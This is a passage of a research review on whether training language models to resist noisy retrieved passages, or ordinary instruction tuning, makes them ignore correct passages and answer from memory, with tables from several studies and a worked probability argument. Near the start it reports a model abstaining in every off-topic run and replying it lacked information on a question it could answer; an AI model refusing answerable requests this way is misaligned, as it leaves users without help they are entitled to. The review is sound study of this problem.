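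Training a model to refuse when the passage doesn't contain the answer avoids rewarding it for answering from memory. SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, labels those questions with an empty string. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) illustrates the drawback of refusals, though with a prompt instead of training. A model told to answer only from the passages abstained in all 147 runs where the passages were off-topic. Without passages, and with a different prompt, it had answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. It also did about six points worse with ordinary search results than with none. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it correctly answered "San Francisco 49ers" from memory, but with search results in the prompt it replied that it did not have enough information. A model trained to refuse might also refuse when the passages do contain the answer,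 which would waste good evidence but would not count as overcorrection.

### When memory is the better bet

When a passage states a false answer, training the model to give the true one also trains it to reject a claim in the passage. An invented calculation, not taken from any of these papers, shows how this could become a general preference for memory over retrieved passages.

Suppose every passage states one answer, which is false with probability $n$. The model's memory is right with probability $m$, whether or not the passage is right. When both are wrong, they give different answers. Nothing else in the text indicates which passages are false.

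A model that always follows the passage is right with probability $1 - n$, and a model that always follows its memory is right with probability $m$. Following the passage is better only if $1 - n > m$, which is the same as

$$n + m < 1$$

The condition is the same if we consider only cases where the passage and memory disagree. The passage is right and memory wrong with probability $(1-n)(1-m)$, and memory is right and the passage wrong with probability $nm$. The passage is therefore right more often than memory when $(1-n)(1-m) > nm$, which simplifies to $n + m < 1$.

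If the model's memory is right 70% of the time, relying on memory becomes more accurate than relying on the passages once more than 30% of them are false. The table compares a noise rate below that point with one above it.

| Out of 100 questions, with $m = 0.7$ | $n = 0.1$ | $n = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both right, so they agree | 63 | 35 |
| Only the passage right | 27 | 15 |
| Only memory right | 7 | 35 |
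| Both wrong | 3 | 15 |
| All disagreements | 37 | 65 |
| Share of disagreements in which the passage is right | 73% | 23% |
| Share of disagreements in which memory is right | 19% | 54% |

Suppose a developer tries to make a model robust by training it on passages of which half are false. The best simple rule for that training set is to answer from memory when memory and the passage disagree. The developer then connects the model to a good search system that returns a false passage one time in ten. If the model still follows its rule, it is right in only 19% of disagreements, while following the passage would make it right in 73%. Over all questions, it scores 70%, the same as without retrieval, instead of the 90% it would score by following the passages.

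The opposite mismatch also lowers accuracy. If a model learned to follow passages at $n = 0.1$ and is then used with a collection in which half the passages are false, it is right in 23% of disagreements, whereas memory would be right in 54%. Each model learned the better rule for its training data and then applied it at a different noise rate.

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a more general version of this choice. Its theoretical model has one predictor that memorizes answers, another that uses only the labelled examples in the prompt, and a gate that picks whichever has the lower expected error on a given input. The gate becomes more likely to pick the memorizing predictor when irrelevant labels in the prompt raise the other predictor's error, or when seeing the same input many times lowers the memorizing predictor's own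 error. The theory concerns classification, not retrieved documents. But Chan and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a small Google language model, to memorize certain data, and found that this could make it worse at learning from its prompt.

Repetition may matter in robustness training too. Yoran and colleagues went through their training examples five times, and Fang and colleagues twice. If the model starts to remember the answers to its training questions, $m$ rises during training, and answering from memory becomes more likely to be right than following the passage at lower noise rates. Neither paper measured this, but it would fit the results of Longpre and colleagues, whose model stuck to its memory far more often when the answer had appeared in its fine-tuning data.

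### Where the effect should be weak or strong

A real model does not need a single rule for all passages, because it can often tell that one is bad. Suppose it spots a share $d$ of the false passages and never mistakes a true one for false. It can use memory when it spots a false passage and follow the passage otherwise. Among the passages it follows, the false share is then

$$\frac{n(1-d)}{1-nd}$$

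If half of all passages are false and the model's memory is right 70% of the time, the model has to spot 57% of the false passages before the rest are as reliable as its memory. If it spots 80%, only 17% of the remaining passages are false, so it should follow them over its memory. Overcorrection should therefore be weak when false passages are easy to recognize.

One result from Ding and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained Llama-3-8B on passages retrieved for other questions, which are easy for a model to recognize as useless. Given ordinary search results, the trained model answered 45.9% of questions correctly, compared with 46.0% after training on gold passages and 34.8% before fine-tuning. If the irrelevant passages had taught it to ignore retrieved passages in general, it should have scored well below the copy trained on gold passages. But these averages could hide a loss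 of accuracy on conflicts.

The weak point is the assumption that the model never rejects a true passage. Training can make a model better at spotting false passages. After RAAT, for example, the internal states of Fang and colleagues' model formed a distinct group when the prompt contained a counterfactual passage. But that grouping doesn't show which feature of the passages the model learned to recognize. If it learned to recognize the marks that editing leaves, it won't reject a true passage for stating a surprising fact, but if it learned to notice disagreement with its memory, it will treat that fact as false.

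On-topic noise is harder to recognize than random noise. Yoran and colleagues examined questions from Natural Questions that Llama-2-13B answered correctly until they added a bad passage. The model's wrong answer appeared in the added passage 77% of the time when the passage was a low-ranked search result, and 37% of the time when it was random. So an on-topic passage can supply a competing answer even if nobody wrote it to mislead. A training set full of such passages therefore has a higher effective $n$ than one would estimate by counting only its counterfactual passages.

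The effect should also be stronger if the model already knows the answers to the training questions. If its memory is right on 95% of them, relying on memory gives more correct answers than relying on the passages once more than 5% of the passages are false. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) argues similarly, but without numbers, that when many of the target answers are already in memory, fine-tuning strengthens recall and weakens the model's use of the passage. Its remedy is to add training examples in which the passage contradicts the model's memory and the target is the passage's answer.

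A model can also choose between memory and the passage according to its confidence. At $n = 0.1$, it should prefer memory only for facts on which its memory is more than 90% reliable. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* describes this as the usual behaviour of language models, which favour memory for facts they hold with high confidence and defer to the prompt for less familiar ones. This rule limits the damage on obscure subjects but does not help with facts that have changed. Memory is always wrong about those, however reliable it was on the training questions, and a model can be as confident about a former chief executive as about a current one.

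Some noise in the training text may even be necessary. *Training Dynamics of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge Utilization in Language Models* (Kim, 2025) used synthetic text to study what makes a model use both its memory and its prompt well. Balanced use emerged only when the training text had three features that developers usually regard as flaws: repetition within documents, moderate inconsistency within documents, and a skewed distribution in which some facts are much more common than others. The $n + m$ calculation cannot capture this because it assumes the model can already read and remember. It also leaves out how quickly training changes a model's habits. Ordinary models start with a strong tendency to follow passages, and a thousand examples may be too few to reverse it.

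By this reasoning, the recipe of Yoran and colleagues should cause little overcorrection, although its filter for well-known questions should increase it. A third of its passages are off topic, and the others were not written to contradict the model's memory. RAAT uses false passages but keeps a gold passage beside them. The effect should be strongest in a recipe that pairs questions the model already knows with a single fluent, false passage and trains it to give the true answer.

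## Does noise in the training passages make models ignore correct ones?

The reasoning so far predicts overcorrection when a model trains on single unhelpful passages with the true answer as the target. Three research groups found results that fit this prediction. A fourth trained models on up to 50% bad passages and reported no loss. Both sets of results can be right because the groups tested different kinds of questions.

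### Poor search results in training

Longpre and colleagues varied the quality of the training passages and kept the rest of the training the same. They normally trained T5 on the top search result for each question, but for this experiment they trained further copies on a single lower-ranked result instead. They did this with two search methods: dense passage retrieval, which compares learned numerical representations of the question and the passage, and TF-IDF, which compares their words. Worse search results contained the answer less often, so for more of the examples, training could reward only recall from memory.

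They then tested every copy on gold passages altered by entity substitution. With both search methods, the memorization ratio was higher when fewer of the training passages contained the answer, and training on gold passages lowered it.

Rejecting the test passages could be seen as correct, since they were false, but the models probably had not become better at detecting edited passages. The training passages were unedited, so the models had no examples from which to learn what an edited passage looks like. They may instead have learned to rely less on passages, or they may have stored more answers during training because the passages did not supply them. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations, and either could make a model reject a correct passage.

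In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) objected that training on a single passage is unrealistic because most systems retrieve several. They used Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), a version of T5 that processes each passage separately and then uses all of them to write the answer. They trained copies of FiD with between 1 and 100 passages per question. With more passages, at least one is more likely to contain the answer.

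The table shows what happened when each copy read one edited passage. Only the questions differ between rows, because Chen and colleagues tested each copy just on those it had answered correctly before the edit.

| Passages per question in training | Natural Questions: answer retrieved | Natural Questions: memorization ratio | TriviaQA: answer retrieved | TriviaQA: memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
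| 1 | 48.5% | 14.1% | 67.1% | 34.8% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 4.2% | 81.7% | 16.5% |
| 20 | 83.1% | 1.6% | 85.7% | 13.6% |
| 50 | 86.8% | 0.4% | 87.2% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 88.7% | 1.5% | 87.9% | 13.3% |

When the copies trained on 100 passages also read 100 edited ones, their ratios were 3.6% and 8.5%. Chen and colleagues conclude that models memorize little if the search system usually found the answer during training.

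Most of those 100 passages were still useless, since on Natural Questions only about 17 mentioned the answer on average. So a large share of bad passages did not by itself make the model answer from memory, as long as the answer was somewhere in the prompt. This fits the earlier argument that RAAT, which always keeps a gold passage beside the bad one, should do little harm.

A comparison with a second system supports the same conclusion. That system produces an answer from each passage separately and then combines the probabilities, so training pushes it to assign the answer a high probability even when the passage is useless. With five passages, its ratio was 15.3%, versus 4.8% for FiD. The passages it retrieved also lacked the answer more often, so its design may explain only part of the difference.

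The pattern also held on unfamiliar data. When FiD was trained on Natural Questions and tested on TriviaQA, the ratio was 22.9% after training on one passage and 8.6% after training and testing on 100. When it was trained on TriviaQA and tested on Natural Questions, the ratio fell from 20.0% to 5.6%. Stored answers to the training questions are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

The low ratios might not hold for facts that have changed. Chen and colleagues took 55 questions and replaced the old answer in every passage with the most recent correct one. The copy trained on 100 passages still gave the old answer to eight of them (14.5%). When the replacements were random names or dates, it gave the old answer 4.7% of the time on questions from the same set and 2.4% of the time across all of Natural Questions. The kind of replacement therefore seems to matter, although the sample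 is tiny. Whether the new answer was correct may have mattered less, since the copy still gave the old answer 18% of the time when the replacements were drawn at random from the same dataset as the updates. The old answer had appeared in the training data for all but three of the 55 questions.

### Taking the noise out step by step

Li and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They define context noise as training examples that either require an answer the passage does not imply or require the model to ignore a passage that does imply the answer. Their method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), is designed to avoid both and uses the closed-book answer as the target when the passage is irrelevant.

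The full method also uses counterfactual passages, but four training runs omitted them to isolate the effect of noise. The table shows how often each of the four models gave the answer in a counterfactual TriviaQA passage on the paper's controllability test. The rows are ordered from the most noise in the training data to the least.

| Training data | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning: the target is always the true answer | 15% | 37% |
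| KAFT with a loose filter: a passage counts as relevant if it contains the answer | 20% | 51% |
| KAFT with a strict filter: the passage should also imply the answer | 33% | 54% |
| KAFT with a strict filter and without TriviaQA | 52% | 69% |

Adherence rose at every step in both Google models, PaLM and T5 XXL. Overall, it more than tripled in PaLM and nearly doubled in T5. No run included a passage that contradicted the truth, so the models cannot have learned to follow such passages by training on them.

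However, the first and second rows differ in the target for irrelevant passages and the filter, as well as in the amount of noise. Comparing the first and third rows is cleaner, because Li and colleagues built the noisy training set from the KAFT data by removing the counterfactual examples and substituting the true answers. With KAFT's targets, adherence was 18 points higher in PaLM and 17 points higher in T5. But KAFT also trains the model to write after each answer whether the passage was relevant, which could improve its reading regardless of the target answers.

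Comparing the second and third rows shows the effect of the strict filter alone. The filter added 13 points in PaLM but only 3 in T5.

The last step, removing TriviaQA, is the hardest to interpret. It raised adherence by 19 points in PaLM and 15 in T5, although TriviaQA made up only about a tenth of the training mix. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to TriviaQA's passages, which come from a search system and often contain the answer without implying it. But the test questions also come from TriviaQA, so a model that never trained on it has had less opportunity to memorize answers to similar questions. Longpre and colleagues had found that models rely on memory much more when the answer appeared in their training data. Removing another dataset of the same size would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

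Li and colleagues also trained copies on relevant passages alone, which is close to the control a sound test needs. These copies followed counterfactual passages more often than the copies trained with noise.

With PaLM 540B, the largest model, the full KAFT method produced 24 times as much adherence as noisy fine-tuning. Most of that gain came from the counterfactual passages in KAFT's training data, which taught the model directly to prefer the passage in a conflict, so the figure greatly overstates the effect of noise alone. In the runs without counterfactual passages, the largest difference was about 3.5-fold.

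In this experiment, noisy fine-tuning, which trained the model on irrelevant passages with true answers, made PaLM 540B worse at ignoring irrelevant passages. KAFT scored six times as high as noisy fine-tuning at not copying from these passages, but only 1.6 times as high as the original model, so the original model scored almost four times as high as the noisily trained one. Noisy fine-tuning also left the model less likely to follow relevant passages than training on relevant passages alone did.

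### Half the passages bad, and almost no loss

Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues (2024) reached a much more reassuring result in *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned five open models: Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Vicuna with 7, 13 and 33 billion. In each run, 0%, 20% or 50% of the training passages were distractors, and they always trained the model to give the true answer.

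They chose five datasets to cover different kinds of question:

- AmbigQA has general-knowledge questions based on Wikipedia.
- ePQA has questions about products sold on Amazon, which a model is unlikely to have memorized.
- MuSiQue has questions that require facts from at least two passages.
- SciQ has science questions from textbooks.
- TopiOCQA has questions that come up in the middle of a conversation.

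The distractors were meant to be realistic, so each was chosen from ten passages retrieved for the question, taking the one that shared the fewest words with the answer. Only about 2% of the distractors contained more than half of the answer's words. The score is the average share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's output, which avoids penalizing long answers. Each model trained on about 3,000 examples from a dataset and answered 200 test questions. In both training and testing, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge if the passage was unhelpful.

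The next table averages the scores of the five models when training updated all of their weights.

| Dataset | Gold test passage: trained on gold only | Gold test passage: trained on half distractors | Distracting test passage: trained on gold only | Distracting test passage: trained on half distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 75.6 | 74.8 | 15.2 | 41.6 |
| ePQA | 80.0 | 79.0 | 42.2 | 52.7 |
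| MuSiQue | 48.0 | 50.7 | 5.6 | 12.5 |
| SciQ | 81.2 | 81.3 | 30.5 | 55.0 |
| TopiOCQA | 68.7 | 67.8 | 22.8 | 38.0 |

Training with distractors greatly improved scores when the model was given distracting passages and barely changed them when it was given gold passages. Shen and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to ignore bad passages without becoming worse at using good ones.

The individual scores suggest that training with distractors does slight harm. Every model was trained both with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, which uses less compute and trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. Across both methods, there are 50 comparisons between a model trained on gold passages and the same model trained on half distractors. The score with gold passages fell in 36 of them, and the median change was a loss of about one point. The average change was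 smaller, at 0.0 points with full fine-tuning and −0.7 with LoRA, mainly because Llama 2 did much better on MuSiQue when trained with distractors. Training it on gold passages alone had gone badly there. With full fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.7, down from 43.6 before any training. Without the four comparisons that involve Llama 2 and MuSiQue, the average change is −1.2 points.

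A single score from 200 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so a small change in one model's score is weak evidence. The 36 declines are also not independent, because the models answered the same questions. A loss of one point may not come from the distractors themselves, since a training set that is half distractors has only half as many gold passages, and the models were therefore trained on fewer of them. A third copy, trained only on that smaller number of gold passages, would have shown which of the two caused the loss.

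### Can both results be right?

The simplest explanation for the different results is that Shen and colleagues averaged over all gold passages, including those that agree with the model's memory, while the other groups looked only at passages that conflict with it. Such an average can hide a large difference. In Li and colleagues' tests of PaLM 540B, KAFT and noisy fine-tuning performed similarly on ordinary TriviaQA passages but differed 24-fold on conflicts.

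This explanation is incomplete, because the models could not answer many of Shen and colleagues' questions from memory. Models fine-tuned to answer without a passage scored an average of 46 on AmbigQA and 19 on MuSiQue, so the gold passage supplied something the models could not recall for roughly half of the AmbigQA questions and most of the MuSiQue ones. If training on distractors had made the models reject the passage for a tenth of those AmbigQA questions, their average score would have fallen by about 5 points. It fell by less than one point with either type of fine-tuning, which is evidence against a large, general tendency to reject passages.

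The strength of the model's memory is a better explanation. When a model does not know an answer, its closed-book reply is often a guess, and even a weak tendency to rely on the passage will override it. Li and colleagues tested the opposite extreme, facts so familiar that all five of their models knew them. A true passage about such a fact almost always agrees with memory, so creating a conflict required false passages.

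Neither group therefore tested the case that matters most for overcorrection, in which a model firmly remembers something that used to be true and the passage correctly reports the change. The Democratic nomination of 2024 is an example. This case combines the strong memory in Li and colleagues' test with the true passage in Shen and colleagues' test. Noisy training should cause many errors here if a model responds mainly to the strength of its memory, but it may do little damage if the model can tell that the passage is a genuine report. The 55 updated questions from Chen and colleagues come closest to this case, but they are too few to show which happens, and all of those results came from a model with low-noise training.

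The amount of training is another possible explanation. Shen and colleagues trained on about 3,000 examples, once each. Li and colleagues trained PaLM 62B for 40,000 steps of 32 examples, or about 1.3 million examples including repeats, and T5 XXL on about 1.4 million. Chen and colleagues used 300,000 for FiD. A model that still uses the passages after 3,000 examples may learn to ignore them after several hundred times as many, particularly if it also begins to memorize the answers. Nobody has tested this by training the same model on the same mix for different lengths of time.

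These experiments suggest that overcorrection is likely when training is long, the passages are unhelpful with no gold passage beside them, the targets are true answers, and the model knows the facts well. They give little reason to expect it from a short fine-tuning run on ordinary questions.

### Do newer models have the same problem?

Many of these models are several years old. Ding and colleagues studied whether robustness training still matters as models improve, and mainly found that the choice of training passages makes less difference in newer models. On TriviaQA, the gap between the best and worst of four ways of choosing passages shrank from 14.65% with Llama-2-7B to 4.36% with Llama-3-8B.

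These percentages are relative. In accuracy, the gap shrank from 7.4 points with the older model (57.6% against 50.3%) to 2.5 points with the newer one (60.8% against 58.3%). The gap also depends on which methods are included. RAAT reached only 54.4% with Llama-3-8B, and including it would widen the newer model's gap to 6.4 points, close to the older model's.

Of the four training choices, gold passages worked worst for both models. The mix from Yoran and colleagues worked best for Llama-2-7B, and the top search result worked best for Llama-3-8B. Training on imperfect passages thus improved accuracy, but this does not rule out overcorrection. Each test prompt contained five ordinary search results, and a model needs to tolerate noise to do well on those. Gains on noisy prompts could outweigh losses on correct passages that contradict the model's memory, and Ding and colleagues did not score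 such conflicts separately.

Ding and colleagues did find that noisy training passages hurt very small models. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, answered 19.3% of Natural Questions correctly after training on gold passages, but 16.3% after training on passages picked at random from the search results for the same question. Mistral-7B did better with the random passages, scoring 43.9% compared with 41.5% for gold passages. Larger models mostly showed the same pattern as Mistral, though Llama-3-70B did about a point better on this dataset after training on gold passages. Ding and colleagues suggest that small models need clean examples because their abilities are limited. If so, the problem would be difficulty reading the passages, rather than relying too much on memory.

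Overcorrection does not necessarily disappear as models grow. In tests where passages conflicted with what models remembered, larger models tended to ignore the passages more often. When Longpre and colleagues increased the size of T5 from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, its memorization ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% on questions whose answers had appeared in training. Li and colleagues also found that larger versions of T5 and PaLM ignored counterfactual passages more often, both before and after fine-tuning. Larger models remember more, so they have more knowledge that can conflict with a passage. Kortukov and colleagues later found that general-purpose models rarely kept a wrong answer when they read a real passage that corrected it, but those models had not received noise-robustness training.

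Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested eleven models without fine-tuning them, from the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models answered 1,500 questions with 5 to 100 passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The researchers measured how often a model did at least as well with passages as without them, how often adding passages did no harm, and how little its results depended on passage order. Every model scored above 80% on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%.

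High scores like these weaken the case for noise-robustness training, because the models already cope with realistic noise. But a model can score high without using correct passages. One that ignored every passage and always gave its closed-book answer would score 100% on all three measures, because its answers would never be worse than without passages and would not change with the number or order of passages.

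In one experiment, they first asked each model for an answer from memory, then put that answer in the prompt along with the passages. The models became more robust, but the best accuracy they could reach with retrieval seemed to fall for some of them. The experiment changed the prompt rather than the training, so it doesn't demonstrate overcorrection as defined here. But it shows that relying more on memory can raise a model's robustness scores while reducing what it gains from retrieval.

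### The missing experiment

No study published by early December 2026 appears to train a recent model both with and without noisy passages and test both copies on correct passages that contradict the model's memory, although several come close.

The training set in *Lost in the Noise* has four types of example: a question alone, a question with a helpful hint, a question with a distractor, and a question with both. The target is always the answer. The examples with only a distractor are the most likely to cause overcorrection, because the model gets credit for a correct answer that the accompanying text does not supply. The examples with both should counteract this, since the model can earn credit by finding the useful part of the prompt. Comparing models trained with and without the distractor-only examples would be informative if the test included real conflicts. *Where Does Robustness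 Live?* proposes updating only the neurons that matter most for resisting noise. This might preserve the model's ability to follow good passages, but only a test on conflicts could confirm it.

Other studies measure reliance on memory without isolating the effect of noise. *ParamMute* (2025) describes a method that suppresses parts of the network associated with stored knowledge. In one experiment, Llama-3-8B received a gold passage and two other search results, in random order, during both training and testing. On most datasets, the model was more faithful to the gold passage and relied less on memory with this method than with the alternatives. But all the methods used the same noisy passages, so the comparison does not show what effect the noise had.

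The closest study is *Parameters vs. Context* (2026), which introduces a training method called TRACE and tests it on correct and wrong passages. Before TRACE training, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 8% to 13% of questions correctly when given wrong passages, fewer than with no passage. After TRACE training, it answered 87% to 91% correctly when given correct passages, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 85% to 92%. These scores with correct passages were 4 to 18 points higher than with Knowledgeable-R1, another training method.

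These results show that a model trained to resist false passages can still make good use of true ones. They don't establish whether that training made the model use true passages less well, because the rival method is not the same model trained without false passages. The gap between the two methods also shows that the choice of training method can change a model's performance on correct passages by more than ten points. An average over correct and wrong passages could hide a difference of that size.

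A suitable design already exists for another kind of training. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) examines on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes its own answers and learns from a larger model's assessment of them. It separately measures how training affects accuracy on the original document and how it affects the model's response when someone changes the decisive evidence in that document. As the title indicates, accuracy can improve while the response to changed evidence gets worse. Taking both measurements before and after noise-robustness training would reveal any such loss that accuracy alone would miss.

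Changed documents are often false, so the test would also need true ones. *HealthContradict* (2025), a benchmark of conflicting biomedical information, includes a measure for exactly this case. It takes the questions that a model answers wrongly without a passage and counts how many it still gets wrong with a correct one:

$$P_{\text{OR}} = \frac{N(\text{wrong without a passage and wrong with a correct one})}{N(\text{wrong without a passage})}$$

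If a model gets 200 questions wrong from memory and still gets 30 of them wrong after reading a correct passage, its rate of failing to correct itself is 15%. A second rate measures how often a wrong passage changes a correct answer to an incorrect one. Noise-robustness training should lower the second rate, but if it overcorrects, it would raise the first. The first rate counts every wrong answer, so testers would also have to check how many of the 30 repeat the model's answer from memory and how many are new mistakes.

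## Does ordinary instruction tuning have the same effect?

A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant by instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning it on requests paired with good responses. Nearly every model that answers from search results has had this training, which is not meant to make models resist bad passages. If instruction tuning also lowers context adherence, a drop after noise-robustness training might come from the fine-tuning itself rather than from the noise.

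Comparisons of finished models suggest that ordinary instruction tuning often has the same effect. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), when a stated belief contradicted a model's memory, most base models went along with it at least as often as their tuned versions did. The exception was Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version agreed with the belief 18.1% more. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much added statements lowered scores on the LRE dataset. In three model families, scores fell by 25.5%, 31.9% and 13.5% for the base models, and by 15.3%, 9.5% and 4.5% for the tuned models. Neither comparison shows when during training the change happens or what causes it.

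### A rise and then a fall

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tested models repeatedly while tuning them. They trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B on three public instruction sets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca) and measured adherence every 50 steps. Their main tests were:

- biographies of 500 real people in which a program had systematically changed details such as names and contributions
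- 400 questions about invented world events, with the answers at varied positions in the passage
- requests to end a famous quotation with the wrong word, such as finishing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy"

When Goyal and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B on TULU, its adherence to the context on the invented events rose from 40% to almost 90% early in training and then gradually declined. On the quotations, it rose from 40% to 70% before falling. Meanwhile, the model's average score on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and reading kept improving. They call this pattern context-parametric inversion, and found it in all three model families and with all three instruction sets. Telling the model in the prompt to put the context first did not prevent it. On the quotations, adherence peaked well before the model had seen all the training data once, so ordinary overfitting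 is an unlikely cause.

In the inversion, adherence falls after reaching a peak, but the tuned model does not necessarily end up below the base model. In the paper's main example, Llama-2-7B's adherence rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%. Testing only the first and last versions would have shown a small gain and missed the loss. A before-and-after test of noise-robustness training could also miss a loss, or it could show only the loss if the "before" model happened to be near its peak.

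Most of these tests use false statements, so lower adherence might just mean better judgement. That explanation fits the quotations less well, because the user is asking for an unusual ending, not making a false claim. A model that writes "fonder" has failed to follow the request.

### Which examples cause the fall?

Goyal and colleagues first checked whether the model was memorizing facts that contradicted the test passages. About 5% of Alpaca's examples contain the name of a country or a capital. They removed these examples, then tested the model on passages that gave countries false capitals, such as Lyon for France. The model's adherence to the passages still rose and then fell during training.

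The fall doesn't seem to come from Alpaca having too few examples with a passage or other supporting text. Only about 30% have any, but training on those alone produced the same fall, and so did training on SQuAD, a reading test in which every passage contains the answer word for word.

The SQuAD result matters for overcorrection in general because it shows that adherence can fall without any bad passages in training. The $n + m$ rule does not predict this shift towards memory, since following the passage is always at least as accurate as relying on memory when no passage is false.

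The result depended on whether the model needed the passage. A model has to read "Emmy loved playing violin in free time" to say which instrument Emmy played, but it can answer the same question about Einstein from memory, so a passage about his violin adds little. A model can also start relying on memory partway through a response, such as a list of the top five goalscorers from a country named in the context. During training, it predicts each word from the correct earlier words, so after the first player's name it can work out the rest without using the country again.

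To find such examples, Goyal and colleagues measured how improbable each target response was under the model without the supporting text. They then removed the 25% of examples whose responses were easiest to predict. Training on the remaining Alpaca examples barely reduced adherence, and training on the remaining SQuAD examples did not reduce it.

### How the rise and fall could happen

Goyal and colleagues explain the pattern with a very small model that has one layer and one attention head. An attention head decides how much weight to give each earlier word when the model computes the next one. The input has three parts: a context word, a subject and a relation, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". The score of a possible answer $a$ is

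$$z_a = \sigma_c\,v_c(a) + \sigma_s\,v_s(a) + \sigma_r\,v_r(a)$$

The attention weights on the context word, the subject and the relation are $\sigma_c$, $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_r$. Each $v$ measures how strongly the corresponding word points to the answer $a$. If the model needs the passage, only the context word points to the right answer. If the fact is already stored in the model, the subject also points to the right answer, and more strongly than the context word does.

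The argument then has three steps:

1. Early in training, the examples that need the passage have a high loss, so they dominate the update. Attention to the context word rises and attention to the subject falls.
2. The loss on those examples drops. The examples that memory can answer now have more influence, and the subject is the better predictor for them, so the next update moves attention back towards the subject.
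3. In a knowledge conflict, the context word points to one answer and the subject to another. The model's preference between the two answers therefore follows its attention, up and then down.

They measure this preference as the context answer's share of the combined probability of the two answers:

$$M_C = \frac{p(\text{context answer})}{p(\text{context answer}) + p(\text{remembered answer})}$$

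This is one minus the memorization ratio, computed with probabilities instead of counts. The proof shows that $M_C$ rises after the first update and falls after the second.

The shift towards memory is stronger when the training data includes examples of pure recall, which have no context word. These examples increase the push towards the subject and leave the push towards the context unchanged. The shift is also stronger if training can change the $v$ terms as well, because the model then starts to memorize the answers to examples that used to need the passage.

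A calculation with invented numbers shows why memorization may matter most. It leaves out the relation, so $a$ is now the share of attention on the context word and $1 - a$ is the share on the subject. Suppose the right answer leads its only rival by $4a$ in examples that need the passage, and by $2a + 4(1-a)$ in an equal number of examples that memory can answer. The loss for each example is $\ln(1 + e^{-\text{lead}})$. The table shows each group's pull on $a$, which is how fast the group's loss would fall if $a$ moved in whichever direction lowers it.

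| Attention on the context word | Pull towards the context | Pull towards memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.24 |

The pulls balance when attention is about 0.79. If training takes small steps, attention rises to that point and stays there. It falls back only if a large step first carries it too far, which may be why the proof guarantees a reversal for some learning rate rather than for every learning rate. If the model memorizes the answers in the first group, so that the subject contributes 3 to the lead and the lead becomes $4a + 3(1-a)$, the balance point drops to about 0.1. Memorization can therefore produce a long, gradual decline without overshoot.

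Real models are far more complicated. Goyal and colleagues found that Llama's average attention to the context rose and then fell during training on Alpaca, but they make no causal claim about this pattern.

The theory does not cover irrelevant passages, but a training example that pairs one with the true answer resembles pure recall. If the theory extends to such examples, it would predict that they add to the drift that gold passages about well-known facts can cause by themselves. Only a comparison with a copy of the model trained on gold passages alone can separate the two effects.

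It is less clear how much the inversion affects correct passages. When Kortukov and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on ordinary question-answering data, the model kept slightly fewer of its wrong answers after reading real passages that corrected them. They tested facts the model had wrong, whereas the capitals and altered biographies mostly concern facts it had right. Tuning may mainly strengthen memories that were already firm.

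### Remedies that help only in places

The most direct remedy is to remove the examples a model can answer from memory. But many instruction sets do not separate the request from its supporting text, so developers cannot easily measure which examples require that text. Goyal and colleagues tried two alternatives.

One remedy was to add passages altered by entity substitution, with the altered answer as the target. For Alpaca, the added passages equalled 10% of the dataset's original size. Adherence improved markedly on the altered biographies, which resemble the added passages, but not on the quotations. Accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. Goyal and colleagues suggest that this is because the added examples discourage factual answers, which SQuAD requires. If so, the model had not simply learned to copy from the passage, since copying would have worked on SQuAD. For TULU, the added passages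 made up only 1% of the data. SQuAD accuracy did not change significantly, but adherence on the biographies improved very little, and adherence still declined during training.

The other remedy was to train only the weights that control where attention goes and freeze the ones that store facts. This raised adherence on the invented events, but not on the biographies or quotations, and it can lower scores on standard tests. Memorization during tuning is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the fall.

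### The chat format

A model can also fail to use a passage because it does not find the relevant sentence. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could find a sentence hidden in a long stretch of irrelevant text. Their example is about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. The score is the share of the sentence's keywords that appear in the response. The test does not measure knowledge conflict, because the model is unlikely to have a strong competing answer in memory.

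Wang and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Most did worse after tuning, but only when the prompt used a chat template, the markers that show which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Without the template, the tuned models did much better, and some outperformed their base versions, so tuning had not destroyed their ability to find the sentence. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, recovered 92.1% of the keywords with the template and 95.8% without it.

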